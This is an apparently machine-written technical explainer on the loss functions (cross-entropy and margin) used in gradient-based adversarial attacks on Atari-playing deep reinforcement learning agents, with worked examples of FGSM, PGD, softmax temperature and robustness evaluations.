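# Loss functions for adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents

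## How small changes to the screen mislead a game-playing agent

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to make a series of decisions, such as the moves in a video game. The trained network, or agent, receives a description of its situation (in a game, the pixels on the screen) and picks an action. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to those pixels that leads the agent to pick a different action. Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers, and Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied such attacks to agents that play Atari games in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. To find the change, the attacker chooses a loss function, a formula that scores each candidate image, and searches for an image with a high score. Different formulas lead to different images, some of which may only change the agent's actions while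 others make it lose.

### Agents, Q-values and policies

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the environment is in some state, meaning all the facts that determine what can happen next. The agent receives an observation of that state, which may leave out some of the facts, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. According to *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018), the reward in Pong, the Atari version of table tennis, is +1 when the ball leaves the screen on the opponent's side, −1 when it leaves on the agent's side and 0 otherwise, so the reward is 0 at nearly every step.

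Training aims to maximize an agent's return, the sum of its rewards over a whole game. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write the return as $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

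There are two common ways to build a policy out of a neural network, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call value-based and policy-based. The standard value-based design is the deep Q-network, or DQN. It outputs one number for each available action, the Q-value $Q(s,a)$: an estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, every time. A policy network skips the estimates and outputs a probability for each action. Its last layer is a softmax, which turns any list of scores $z_a$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

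$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a/T}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature $T$ puts more probability on the top score. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T=1$, and about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T=0.5$.

Some attacks on DQNs also use softmax, although DQNs don't need it to play. An attacker needs a gradient, which lists how much the loss would rise or fall if each pixel changed slightly. Choosing the action with the highest Q-value gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a pixel almost never changes which action comes first. Huang and colleagues therefore applied a softmax with $T=1$ to the Q-values when computing the attack, while the agent still took the action with the highest Q-value.

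### The Atari screen as a list of numbers

Most experiments in this field use the same input format. The preprocessing converts the screen to grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels, rescales the brightness to between 0 and 1, and stacks the last four frames, because a single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. The resulting input has $84 \times 84 \times 4 = 28{,}224$ numbers. The agent usually chooses an action once every four frames, and the game repeats that action in between, so a wrong choice lasts four frames.

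An ordinary digital image stores each grey value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. On the 0-to-1 scale, neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart, or about 0.0039. A budget of 1/255 therefore lets the attacker change each pixel by one grey level, say from 120 to 121, which nobody would notice by eye.

A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level, so an 8-bit image cannot hold the change, and rounding restores the original picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier should not respond to differences smaller than the precision of its input. Yet in many of the cases that Huang and colleagues tried, changes of 0.001 per pixel cut the agent's score by half or more. An attacker with this budget has to alter the decimal numbers that enter the network directly, because changing an 8-bit copy of the frames requires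 a budget of at least 1/255.

### The observation attack

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the setting its usual formal shape. Papers tend to write $s$ both for the state and for the stack of frames that stands in for it. With that shorthand, one step of an attack on a DQN looks like this:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q(s_t+\delta_t,\,a),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim p(\,\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad \|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon$$

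The attacker adds a change $\delta_t$ to the frames, and the agent picks its action from the altered frames $s_t+\delta_t$, but the environment updates from the true state $s_t$. If the altered pixels make the ball look lower than it is, the real ball still follows its original path. The size of $\delta_t$ is limited to a budget $\varepsilon$. Without a limit, the problem would be trivial because the attacker could replace the whole screen.

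Schott and colleagues point out that an altered observation affects the rest of the game only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. An attack may change a DQN's Q-values a lot, but if the same action still has the highest value, the game continues as it would have without the attack. When a policy network instead draws its action at random, a shift in the probabilities can matter even if the most likely action stays the same.

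Computing the gradient requires the network's parameters. An attack is white-box if the attacker has them and black-box if not. A black-box attacker has two main options. One is to send the network hundreds or thousands of trial images and watch the outputs. The other is to train a substitute network on the same game and attack that, in the hope that the altered frames also mislead the real target. Huang and colleagues tested substitute networks in two settings. In the first, the attacker knew the training algorithm but not the random starting weights, and in the second, the attacker knew neither. The attacks weakened as the attacker knew less, but in most games they still caused a significant drop in score, especially when the attacker could change the frames more.

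### Three ways to measure a change, and the fast gradient sign method

The size of a change to a list of 28,224 numbers can be measured in several ways. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number, the $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring signs. Both an $\ell_\infty$ bound and an $\ell_1$ bound permit a faint change everywhere, but the $\ell_1$ bound also permits a drastic change to a few pixels. Researchers currently tend to use $\ell_\infty$ for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions, and the software library *RoAd-RL* (2026) uses it by default for these agents.

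The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from asking what the best change would be if the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the input. For small changes,

$$L(s+\delta)\approx L(s)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

and the attacker wants to make that sum as large as possible. Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound each pixel has its own separate allowance of $\varepsilon$, so the best move is to spend all of it on every pixel, upwards where $g_i$ is positive and downwards where it is negative:

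$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

The expected gain in the loss is $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. Goodfellow and colleagues used this sum to explain why invisible changes can have such large effects. If the average size of $g_i$ is $m$ and there are $n$ pixels, the gain is $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. For an Atari input and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the gain is about $28m$. Random noise of the same size changes the loss far less, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. If all the $g_i$ have about the same magnitude, the noise's typical effect is around $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or $0.17m$ for the same input, which is about 168 times smaller.

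The other two norms need budgets of comparable size. With $d$ for the number of inputs, Huang and colleagues allowed $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ under $\ell_2$ and $\varepsilon d$ under $\ell_1$, the sizes that a change of $\varepsilon$ in every pixel would have. Under $\ell_2$ the best change points straight along the gradient:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\;\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Under $\ell_1$, a unit of change counts equally toward the limit at every pixel, so the attacker pushes the pixel with the largest $|g_i|$ to black or white, then moves on to the next largest until the total change reaches the limit. At $\varepsilon=0.001$ the limit is about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 pixel values from fully black to fully white.

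A made-up case with four pixels shows the difference. Take $g=(3,\,-1,\,0.5,\,0)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and suppose that each pixel has room to move.

| Bound | Budget | Best change $\delta$ | Predicted gain in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.1 per pixel | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.45 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.2 | (0.19, −0.06, 0.03, 0) | 0.64 |
| $\ell_1$ | 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1.20 |

Huang and colleagues found that the $\ell_1$ attack did the most damage at a given $\varepsilon$. Part of that advantage comes from how they matched the budgets, since every change that the $\ell_\infty$ bound allows also satisfies the $\ell_2$ bound, and every change that the $\ell_2$ bound allows also satisfies the $\ell_1$ bound. The $\ell_1$ attack's changes are also easier to see. In one Pong frame, it drew a fake ball below the real one.

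None of these norms measures whether a change alters what an image means. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) cites work by Sun, Liu, Ding and Zheng showing that norm-bounded attacks often leave an image's meaning unchanged, and that an image-generating diffusion model can produce attacks that change it. The fake ball suggests that an attack with a loose enough $\ell_1$ budget can sometimes change it too. An agent that withstands every change within 1/255 may well still fail against an attacker who changes what the scene shows.

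### Taking several small steps

FGSM uses a linear approximation of the loss to take a single step to the edge of the budget. This is correct for an exactly linear model, but deep networks are only piecewise linear, so the gradient at the original image may point the wrong way further out. Suppose the loss starts at 0, rises by 1 per unit of change up to a change of 0.3, then falls by 2 per unit. With a budget of 1, FGSM follows the initial slope to a change of 1, where the loss is −1.1. Repeated steps of 0.1 would reach the peak at 0.3 and stay near it.

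Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes those smaller steps. Despite the name, an attacker who wants a high loss uses it to climb. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget the procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from the original frames, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered frames.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
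4. Project: pull any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

PGD with a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original frames is the same as FGSM. Schott and colleagues estimate that FGSM takes one forward and one backward pass through the network for each attacked observation, while PGD takes tens to hundreds of each. The extra computation can make the attack much more damaging. When Zhang and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255 against ordinary DQNs, the Pong agent's score fell from a perfect +21 to −21, the worst possible, and the score in Freeway, a road-crossing game, fell from 34 to 0.

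PGD may come close to finding the best change available. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The runs ended at many different altered images with similar final losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would find much better ones. This evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, so it suggests but doesn't establish that the same is true for Q-networks.

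Mądry and colleagues also gave a useful way to sort attacks, by separating the loss $L$ from the method used to maximise it. An attack poses the problem $\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(s+\delta)$, and FGSM and PGD are two ways of trying to solve it. Either method works with almost any differentiable loss, and switching from FGSM to PGD does not change the attacker's goal. Taking more steps raises the loss, but if the loss does not measure harm to the agent, the extra steps may not do more harm.

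### A changed action and a lost point

An attack's effectiveness can be measured in two ways. Attack success is the share of attacked steps on which the agent's action changes, and attack impact is the fall in the agent's score. An attack can easily do well on one measure and poorly on the other, as in Pong.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared two moments in one game. At step 25 the ball was far from the agent's paddle, and altering the frame had no effect on the reward. At step 84 the ball was close, and a small change to the frame switched the agent's action from up to down, making it miss the ball. The Q-values below are invented to show the pattern one would expect at such moments.

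| Moment | Q(up) | Q(stay) | Q(down) | Cost of going down instead of up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball far away | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Ball about to arrive | 0.90 | −0.20 | −0.95 | 1.85 |

An attack that turns "up" into "down" at both moments has a success rate of 100 per cent, and nearly all of its impact comes from the second row. An attack that changed only the second action would have a success rate of 50 per cent but nearly the same impact. When the ball is close, the impact also depends on which wrong action the agent takes. It is 1.10 for staying put and 1.85 for going down.

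Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, make the same point about teams of agents that send each other messages. Many tasks have several good solutions, so a different action may lead to a similar outcome. They add that the most harmful action may also be the hardest to induce. An attacker who insists on it will probably fail more often.

The two quantities are nearly the same in image classification, so the difference between them is easy to miss there. Each test photograph comes with a correct label, any other answer counts as an error, and the next photograph is unrelated. In a game such as Pong, no one supplies the correct action for each frame, a different action isn't necessarily an error, and each action can affect later frames. Huang and colleagues dealt with the missing labels by assuming that the agent plays well and treating its preferred action as the correct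 one. That is reasonable for an agent that wins 21 to 0, but less so for a mediocre one, because pushing it off its preferred action may improve its play. Some of the systems that Standen and colleagues attacked scored higher under attack than without it.

Each action also helps determine which frames the agent sees next, so an attacker can choose when to attack as well as how. A game of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible sets of steps to attack. Lin and colleagues attacked only when the agent's softmax probability was much higher for its most likely action than for its least likely one. Across five Atari games, this reduced the reward as much as attacking every step, with about a quarter as many attacks.

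The same dependence limits what an attacker can learn from the table's first row. A Q-value assumes good play from the next step onwards, so 0.02 is how much one wrong move lowers the expected return if the agent can then correct it. Twenty such moves in a row could leave the paddle at the bottom of the screen when the ball arrives at the top. A loss computed one frame at a time doesn't account for this cumulative effect, which is one reason some attackers train a second agent, called a learned adversary, to plan the changes over a whole game.

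## Cross-entropy loss and the agent's preferred action

The first loss that researchers used against game-playing agents came straight from image classification, where an attacker lowers the probability that the network gives to the correct label. In a game, the agent's preferred action on the unaltered frames, $a^*=\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$, takes the place of that label. The untargeted cross-entropy loss is

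$$L(s+\delta)=-\log p_{a^*}(s+\delta)$$

where $p_{a^*}$ is the softmax probability of that action on the altered frames. The loss is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The attacker uses FGSM or PGD to raise it.

The attacker has to choose $a^*$ once, from the original frames, and keep it. If PGD recomputed the preferred action at every step, then once the agent switched from "up" to "down", the next step would push it away from "down", possibly back to "up".

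For a policy network that samples its actions, a higher loss always means a change in behaviour. Raising the loss from 0.1 to 0.7 cuts the probability of the preferred action from about 90 per cent to 50. A DQN takes only its top-ranked action, so a higher loss doesn't always change what it does. Suppose a DQN has three actions and prefers the first. Softmax probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give a loss of 1.08, but the agent still takes the first action. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0 give a lower loss, 0.80, but the agent now takes the second. In general, if the loss is below $\ln 2\approx0.69$, the preferred action still has more than half the probability, so the agent takes it. With $n$ actions, a loss above $\ln n$ means that some other action is now more probable. For 18 actions $\ln n$ is 2.89, so a loss between 0.69 and 2.89 can occur whether or not the attack has worked. Margin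 losses remove this ambiguity by comparing the preferred action with its closest rival.

### The gradient

Like Huang and colleagues, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, compute this loss from a softmax over a DQN's Q-values, because the agent's own all-or-nothing choice gives no useful gradient. Writing $Q_b$ for the Q-value of action $b$ on the altered frames and $T$ for the temperature, the loss becomes

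$$L=-\frac{Q_{a^*}}{T}+\log\sum_b e^{Q_b/T}$$

and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla L=\frac1T\Big(-\nabla Q_{a^*}+\sum_b p_b\nabla Q_b\Big)$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so $\nabla Q_{a^*}$ equals $\sum_b p_b\nabla Q_{a^*}$. Substituting that in, the term for the preferred action cancels and only the rivals remain:

$$\nabla L=\frac1T\sum_{b\neq a^*}p_b\,(\nabla Q_b-\nabla Q_{a^*})$$

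Each bracket is the direction that most quickly closes the gap between one rival and the preferred action. The attack follows the sum of these directions, each weighted by its rival's current probability. The formula does not measure how many points the agent would lose by taking action $b$ in the true state.

Standen and colleagues object that this loss treats all alternative actions as equally good. That is true of the loss itself, which depends only on $p_{a^*}$. If the preferred action has probability 0.4, the loss is the same whether the other two actions have probabilities 0.6 and 0 or 0 and 0.6. The gradient, however, favours alternatives that are already likely. In a DQN these have high Q-values, so choosing them by mistake reduces the agent's expected return least.

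The invented Pong values from the previous section show how this plays out. With the ball about to arrive, the Q-values were 0.90 for "up", −0.20 for "stay" and −0.95 for "down". At $T=1$ "stay" has a weight of 0.22 and "down" a weight of 0.11, although going down is the worse mistake. Now suppose that the frame has two pixels and that the Q-values respond to them in straight lines:

| | Starting value | Change per unit of pixel 1 | Change per unit of pixel 2 | Weight at $T=1$ |
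|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(stay) − Q(up) | −1.10 | +3 | +1 | 0.22 |
| Q(down) − Q(up) | −1.85 | −4 | +1 | 0.11 |

For pixel 1 the gradient is $0.22\times3-0.11\times4$, or roughly 0.2, so FGSM brightens it. For pixel 2 both terms are positive, so FGSM brightens that too. With a budget of 0.4, this puts "stay" 0.50 ahead of "up", and the agent stays put and loses 1.10. If the attacker had darkened pixel 1 instead, with the same budget, "down" would have been 0.15 ahead of "up" and the agent would have lost 1.85, so the gradient led to the less damaging mistake.

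*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes the same trade-off in problems with two actions. The closer the actions' values are, the more likely an agent is to confuse them, but the less value it loses by doing so. Cross-entropy tends to produce these easy, less harmful mistakes, whereas a worst-action loss is aimed at the more harmful ones.

### Temperature and saturation

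Temperature changes these weights. At $T=3$ the weight of "stay" is only 1.28 times that of "down", so the gradient for pixel 1 turns negative, FGSM darkens the pixel, and the agent goes down. The attack causes the more serious mistake here only by chance. Raising the temperature very high gives every rival the same weight, which removes the preference for mild mistakes but doesn't create one for serious mistakes. At a very low temperature, nearly all the rivals' weight goes to the runner-up.

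Low temperatures also cause numerical trouble. When the preferred action has a large lead, the other actions' probabilities are close to 0, and so is the gradient. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so this wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic, but it can matter once values are rounded. Most networks run in single precision, where adding anything smaller than about $6\times10^{-8}$ to 1 gives 1. The softmax divides by a sum of the form $1+e^{-\text{lead}/T}$, so at $T=1$ the computed probability of the preferred action is exactly 1 once the lead reaches about 17.

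The effect is clearest in the way that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient (here at $T=1$):

$$\nabla L=(p_{a^*}-1)\nabla Q_{a^*}+\sum_{b\neq a^*}p_b\nabla Q_b$$

When $p_{a^*}$ rounds to 1, the first term vanishes while the tiny rival terms remain. The gradient then reflects only how the pixels affect the rivals' values, so the attack can easily increase the preferred action's lead. Suppose that brightening a pixel makes the whole scene look better for the agent, adding 5 to the preferred action's value and 4 to its rival's. The true gradient is negative, since darkening the pixel narrows the lead. The rounded gradient keeps only the rival's +4, so FGSM brightens the pixel and the lead grows. At a lead between 87 and 104, depending on the hardware, the rivals' probabilities also round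 to 0, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the frame unchanged.

An attack that fails in this way can make a weak network look strong. Croce and Hein attacked an image classifier that labelled 81.3 per cent of its test images correctly. PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 78.9 per cent, while PGD with a margin loss lowered it to about 40 per cent. The cross-entropy gradient was zero at almost every pixel. Dividing the classifier's output scores by a constant, which is equivalent to raising the temperature, made the cross-entropy attack work much better. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace such failures to rounding and underflow. They divide the scores by the current gap between the two highest, then multiply by a constant that they derive to keep the error small. For a DQN, this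 would amount to setting a new temperature for every frame.

Whether this matters on Atari depends on how far the best action's value leads the second-best. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the average lead after training on Seaquest was 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026), which tests agents on 57 Atari games, repeats those figures and describes gaps between action values as often quite small. In Pong, the scoring limits the gap to about two points if the Q-values are accurate, because a single wrong move followed by good play can at worst make the agent lose a rally that it would have won.

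At $T=1$, then, a DQN's lead on these games is far below 17. On Seaquest the softmax may well be too flat. If 17 rival actions all trailed by 0.04, the preferred action would have a probability of 0.058, barely above the 0.056 from an even split among 18 actions. When the probabilities are this even, the gradient lowers the preferred action's Q-value relative to the average of its rivals, although the attack needs only one rival to overtake it.

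Saturation becomes a practical concern at lower temperatures. When Hussenot and colleagues computed fixed masks to steer a DQN towards chosen actions, they used $T=0.1$, which they wanted to be low enough for the softmax to resemble the agent's real choice but high enough to avoid numerical errors. A lead of about 1.7 saturates the softmax at this temperature, and decisive moments in Pong could plausibly produce one. Even at $T=1$, where saturation takes a lead of about 17, agents trained on raw game scores could reach it, because one event can be worth hundreds of points. Policy networks could too, because their output scores aren't estimates of reward and have no natural ceiling.

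### The first experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the loss with FGSM on four games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents with DQN and with two algorithms that produce policy networks, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation). For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and used up to three of those that scored within 80 per cent of the best. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, had only one such agent. Each result is an average over ten plays of the game.

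Scores fell in every combination. The DQN agents were the most fragile, especially under $\ell_\infty$ changes on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. With one to three agents per combination, that ranking is suggestive at best, and the experiment doesn't identify its cause, because the agents differ in both how they train and what they output. A DQN switches actions completely when two nearly equal Q-values swap order, while a policy network shifts its probabilities gradually.

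Black-box attacks through substitute networks were usually weaker, but for most games the $\ell_1$ attack harmed an agent trained with a different algorithm nearly as much as it harmed its original target. This is probably because any network that has learned the game responds similarly to large changes in a few pixels, such as the addition of a fake ball.

An agent might fail under any disturbance of the same size, so these results don't show that the gradient causes the failure. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, tested this on an A3C agent playing Pong from frames of 42 by 42 pixels. They used the same loss with FGSM at budgets of 0.001 and 0.005, and compared it with random noise added to every pixel. Noise of up to 0.02 made little difference to the score and noise of 0.05 or more damaged it severely, while FGSM succeeded at far lower levels.

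They drew the noise uniformly from between 0 and an upper limit, so unlike FGSM, it could only brighten pixels. At the 0.05 level, it brightened the whole screen by 0.025 on average, and some of the damage may come from that shift. If so, the comparison makes noise look more harmful than it is and understates FGSM's advantage.

Later tests of random noise gave similar results. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent averaged 20.6 points in Pong without noise and 20.7 with random noise of 0.001. On Space Invaders, the average was 952 without noise and 769 with noise of 0.014 (about three and a half grey levels), with a spread of around 200 points in each case. Hussenot and colleagues attacked Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on Space Invaders. Gradient attacks cut its score by more than half with budgets of at most a tenth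 of a grey level on the 0-to-255 scale. Gaussian noise under the same limit lowered the score much less.

### Where the loss's assumptions fail

Cross-entropy reliably lowers an agent's score only if the agent plays well and any other action would be worse. A weak agent does not meet the first condition. *RoAd-RL* includes an agent trained on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, another way to train a policy network). Its reward peaked at 122.5 in training, against 273.4 for a DQN. Averaged over a range of budgets, the PPO agent scored 28 per cent more under FGSM than without an attack, and 43 per cent more under PGD. *RoAd-RL* says only that its attacks maximise a policy loss, so the formula may differ from the one above, but any loss that pushes an agent away from its own choice would have the same problem.

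The second assumption fails even for excellent agents. Kos and Song found that Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects: moving the paddle up, moving it down or doing nothing. *Characterizing the Action-Generalization Gap in Deep Q-Learning* (2022) notes that its six test games need fewer than the full set of 18 Atari actions, and that which actions are similar often depends on the situation. Sometimes even actions with different effects are interchangeable. In the racing game Enduro, according to *Maximum Entropy Dueling Network Architecture in Atari Domain* (2021), steering left or right matters only when there is an obstacle on the road.

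Duplicate actions are a particular problem for cross-entropy, because a copy of the preferred action is usually its closest rival. Take the Pong values again, with two copies of each action:

| Rival | Combined weight at $T=1$ | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The other "up" | 0.34 | 0 |
| Both "stay" actions | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| Both "down" actions | 0.11 | 1.85 |

Half of the total weight goes toward switching from one copy of "up" to the other, which has no effect on the game. If the network rated both copies identically on every possible frame, their gradients would cancel and the duplicate would not weaken the attack. But a DQN has a separate output for each action, and small differences between the two outputs let an altered frame reverse their order. The attacker would then record a success even though the paddle moved as before.

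One reason the loss works so well despite these weaknesses is that most experiments attack every frame, and mistakes that each do little harm can add up over a game, as *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) also notes. The loss would be a poor choice for an attacker who could alter only a few frames.

### The default in current evaluations

The loss remains the usual test of an agent's resistance. Standen and colleagues, writing in 2026, call it the default for both FGSM and PGD. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists PGD among the state-of-the-art attacks on image inputs, together with MinBest, a name for the attack of Huang and colleagues. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) tests its Atari agents with ten-step untargeted PGD and with MinBest,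 both of which minimise the probability of the preferred action. With a budget of 1/255, ordinary DQNs scored as follows, averaged over 50 games:

| Game | No attack | PGD | MinBest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,317.2 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are at or near the lowest possible, so tests on an undefended DQN at this budget can't show whether another loss would do more damage. A useful comparison of losses needs a smaller budget, fewer attacked frames or an agent trained to resist attacks.

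The two tests can give very different scores for agents of that last kind. At 5/255, one defended agent scored 3,074 on RoadRunner under PGD and 12,324 under MinBest. Another scored 1,093 on BankHeist under PGD and 733 under MinBest, so neither test is consistently harder. A high score on either test doesn't show that an agent can withstand cross-entropy attacks in general, let alone attacks that use a different loss.

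## Margin losses and the gap to the second-best action

A DQN changes its action only when another action's Q-value overtakes that of its preferred action. The margin loss measures how close the nearest rival is to doing so:

$$M(s+\delta)=\max_{b\neq a^*}Q(s+\delta,b)-Q(s+\delta,a^*)$$

As with cross-entropy, the attacker identifies $a^*$ once, from the original frames. On those frames, $M$ is negative, and its size is the preferred action's lead over the second-best action. If $M$ is positive on the altered frames, another action has the highest Q-value and the agent takes it, but if $M$ is negative, the agent keeps its preferred action. Apart from exact ties, the sign of the loss therefore shows whether the attack has worked, which the value of the cross-entropy often doesn't. Some defenders also work on this gap. For example, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*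 (2020) trains agents to keep a margin between their Q-values.

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) proved this property for agents that always take their top-ranked action, and used it in a black-box attack. The attacker sees only the agent's action probabilities, so the attack computes the margin from those. Softmax preserves the order of the actions, so the margin keeps the same sign. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and varies its best candidates, searches for a few pixels to alter and their new values. They tested the attack on agents trained with four algorithms on six Atari games. In Breakout, altering a single pixel, about 0.01 per cent of the input, significantly lowered the scores of all four agents.

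A margin between probabilities flattens when the softmax saturates. Taking the logarithms of the probabilities first avoids this because $\log p_b-\log p_{a^*}$ equals $(Q_b-Q_{a^*})/T$, provided the probabilities have not already rounded to 0 or 1.

### The smallest change that works

The margin loss comes from attacks on image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes how Carlini and Wagner used it to search for the smallest change that makes a classifier choose a label $t$. Their attack minimises

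$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x+\delta)-Z_t(x+\delta),\;0\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's score for label $i$ before the softmax, known as a logit, and the constant $c$ sets the importance of success relative to size. The second term is positive while another label leads. Once $t$ leads, the term is 0, and the search only has to shrink the change.

An older attack had cross-entropy in that position. Cross-entropy never quite reaches 0, so it goes on rewarding a bigger lead. Suppose that there are two labels, that $t$ trails by 0.5, and that brightening one pixel by $d$ closes the gap by $d$. The smallest change that works is 0.5. With the margin, the search settles on $d=c/2$ if $c$ is below 1, which is too little, and on exactly 0.5 for every larger $c$. With cross-entropy at $T=1$, it settles on 0.5 only if $c$ is exactly 2. At $c=10$ it settles on about 1.42, nearly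 three times the necessary change. (A change of exactly 0.5 produces a tie, so in practice the attacker asks for a slight lead.)

The same loss also works with a fixed budget. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) describes a version of PGD that differs from the usual one only by maximising the margin instead of cross-entropy. After the decision flips, this search uses whatever budget remains to widen the rival's lead. The wider lead doesn't change a DQN's action, but it may help the attack survive later rounding of the pixels. Papers use the names Carlini and Wagner for both kinds of search, so readers can't tell from the name alone which one a paper ran.

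Lin and colleagues used the smallest-change search against game-playing DQN and A3C agents, with the least-preferred action as $t$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) uses it to measure the distance from a frame to the nearest point at which the agent takes a non-optimal action. This distance is a useful measure of how fragile the agent's decision is, but it doesn't measure how much reward the agent loses by taking the wrong action.

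### One rival or all of them

Write $b^*$ for the current runner-up. The gradient of the margin loss is

$$\nabla M=\nabla Q_{b^*}-\nabla Q_{a^*}$$

The cross-entropy gradient is a weighted sum of the differences between the gradient of the best action's logit and that of each other action's logit. The margin loss uses only the difference for the second-best action. With two actions there is only one difference, so the two gradients point the same way and FGSM produces the same altered frame with either loss.

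With more actions, cross-entropy approaches the margin as the temperature falls:

$$T\cdot L=T\log\Big(1+\sum_{b\neq a^*}e^{(Q_b-Q_{a^*})/T}\Big)\;\longrightarrow\;\max(M,0)\quad\text{as }T\to0$$

While the preferred action ranks first, this limit is 0, so the loss flattens. The direction of its gradient still approaches that of the margin's gradient, because the second-best action's share of the total weight on the non-preferred actions approaches 1. The margin loss gives the same direction without computing exponentials, so it avoids the rounding problems that occur at very low temperatures.

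At ordinary temperatures, the two losses can move a pixel in opposite directions. Each invented case below has a single-pixel frame, Q-values that vary linearly with that pixel, and a preferred action A. The units are arbitrary, and the pixel's value can increase or decrease.

| Case | Action | Q-value | Change per unit of brightness | Brightness change needed to overtake A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
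| Four actions, budget 0.55 | A | 3 | 0 | |
| | B | 2.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| | C and D | 2.4 each | −1 | −0.6 |
| Three actions, budget 0.3 | A | 3 | 0 | |
| | B | 2.5 | +0.1 | +5 |
| | C | 2.0 | −5 | −0.2 |

With four actions, the margin loss targets B, the second-best action, so FGSM brightens the pixel by 0.55. This raises B to 3.05, and the agent takes it. Under cross-entropy at $T=1$, B has a weight of 0.22, while C and D have a combined weight of 0.40, so FGSM darkens the pixel. This raises C and D to 2.95, just below A, so the agent's action stays the same.

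A more thorough search wouldn't help cross-entropy here. The loss is 1.18 at the failed change and 0.99 at the successful one, so an attacker who tried both and kept the one with the higher loss would discard the one that works. Brightening the pixel raises A's probability slightly, from 0.370 to 0.373, because C and D lose more than B gains. Lowering the temperature below about 0.14 would fix this, since B would then outweigh C and D.

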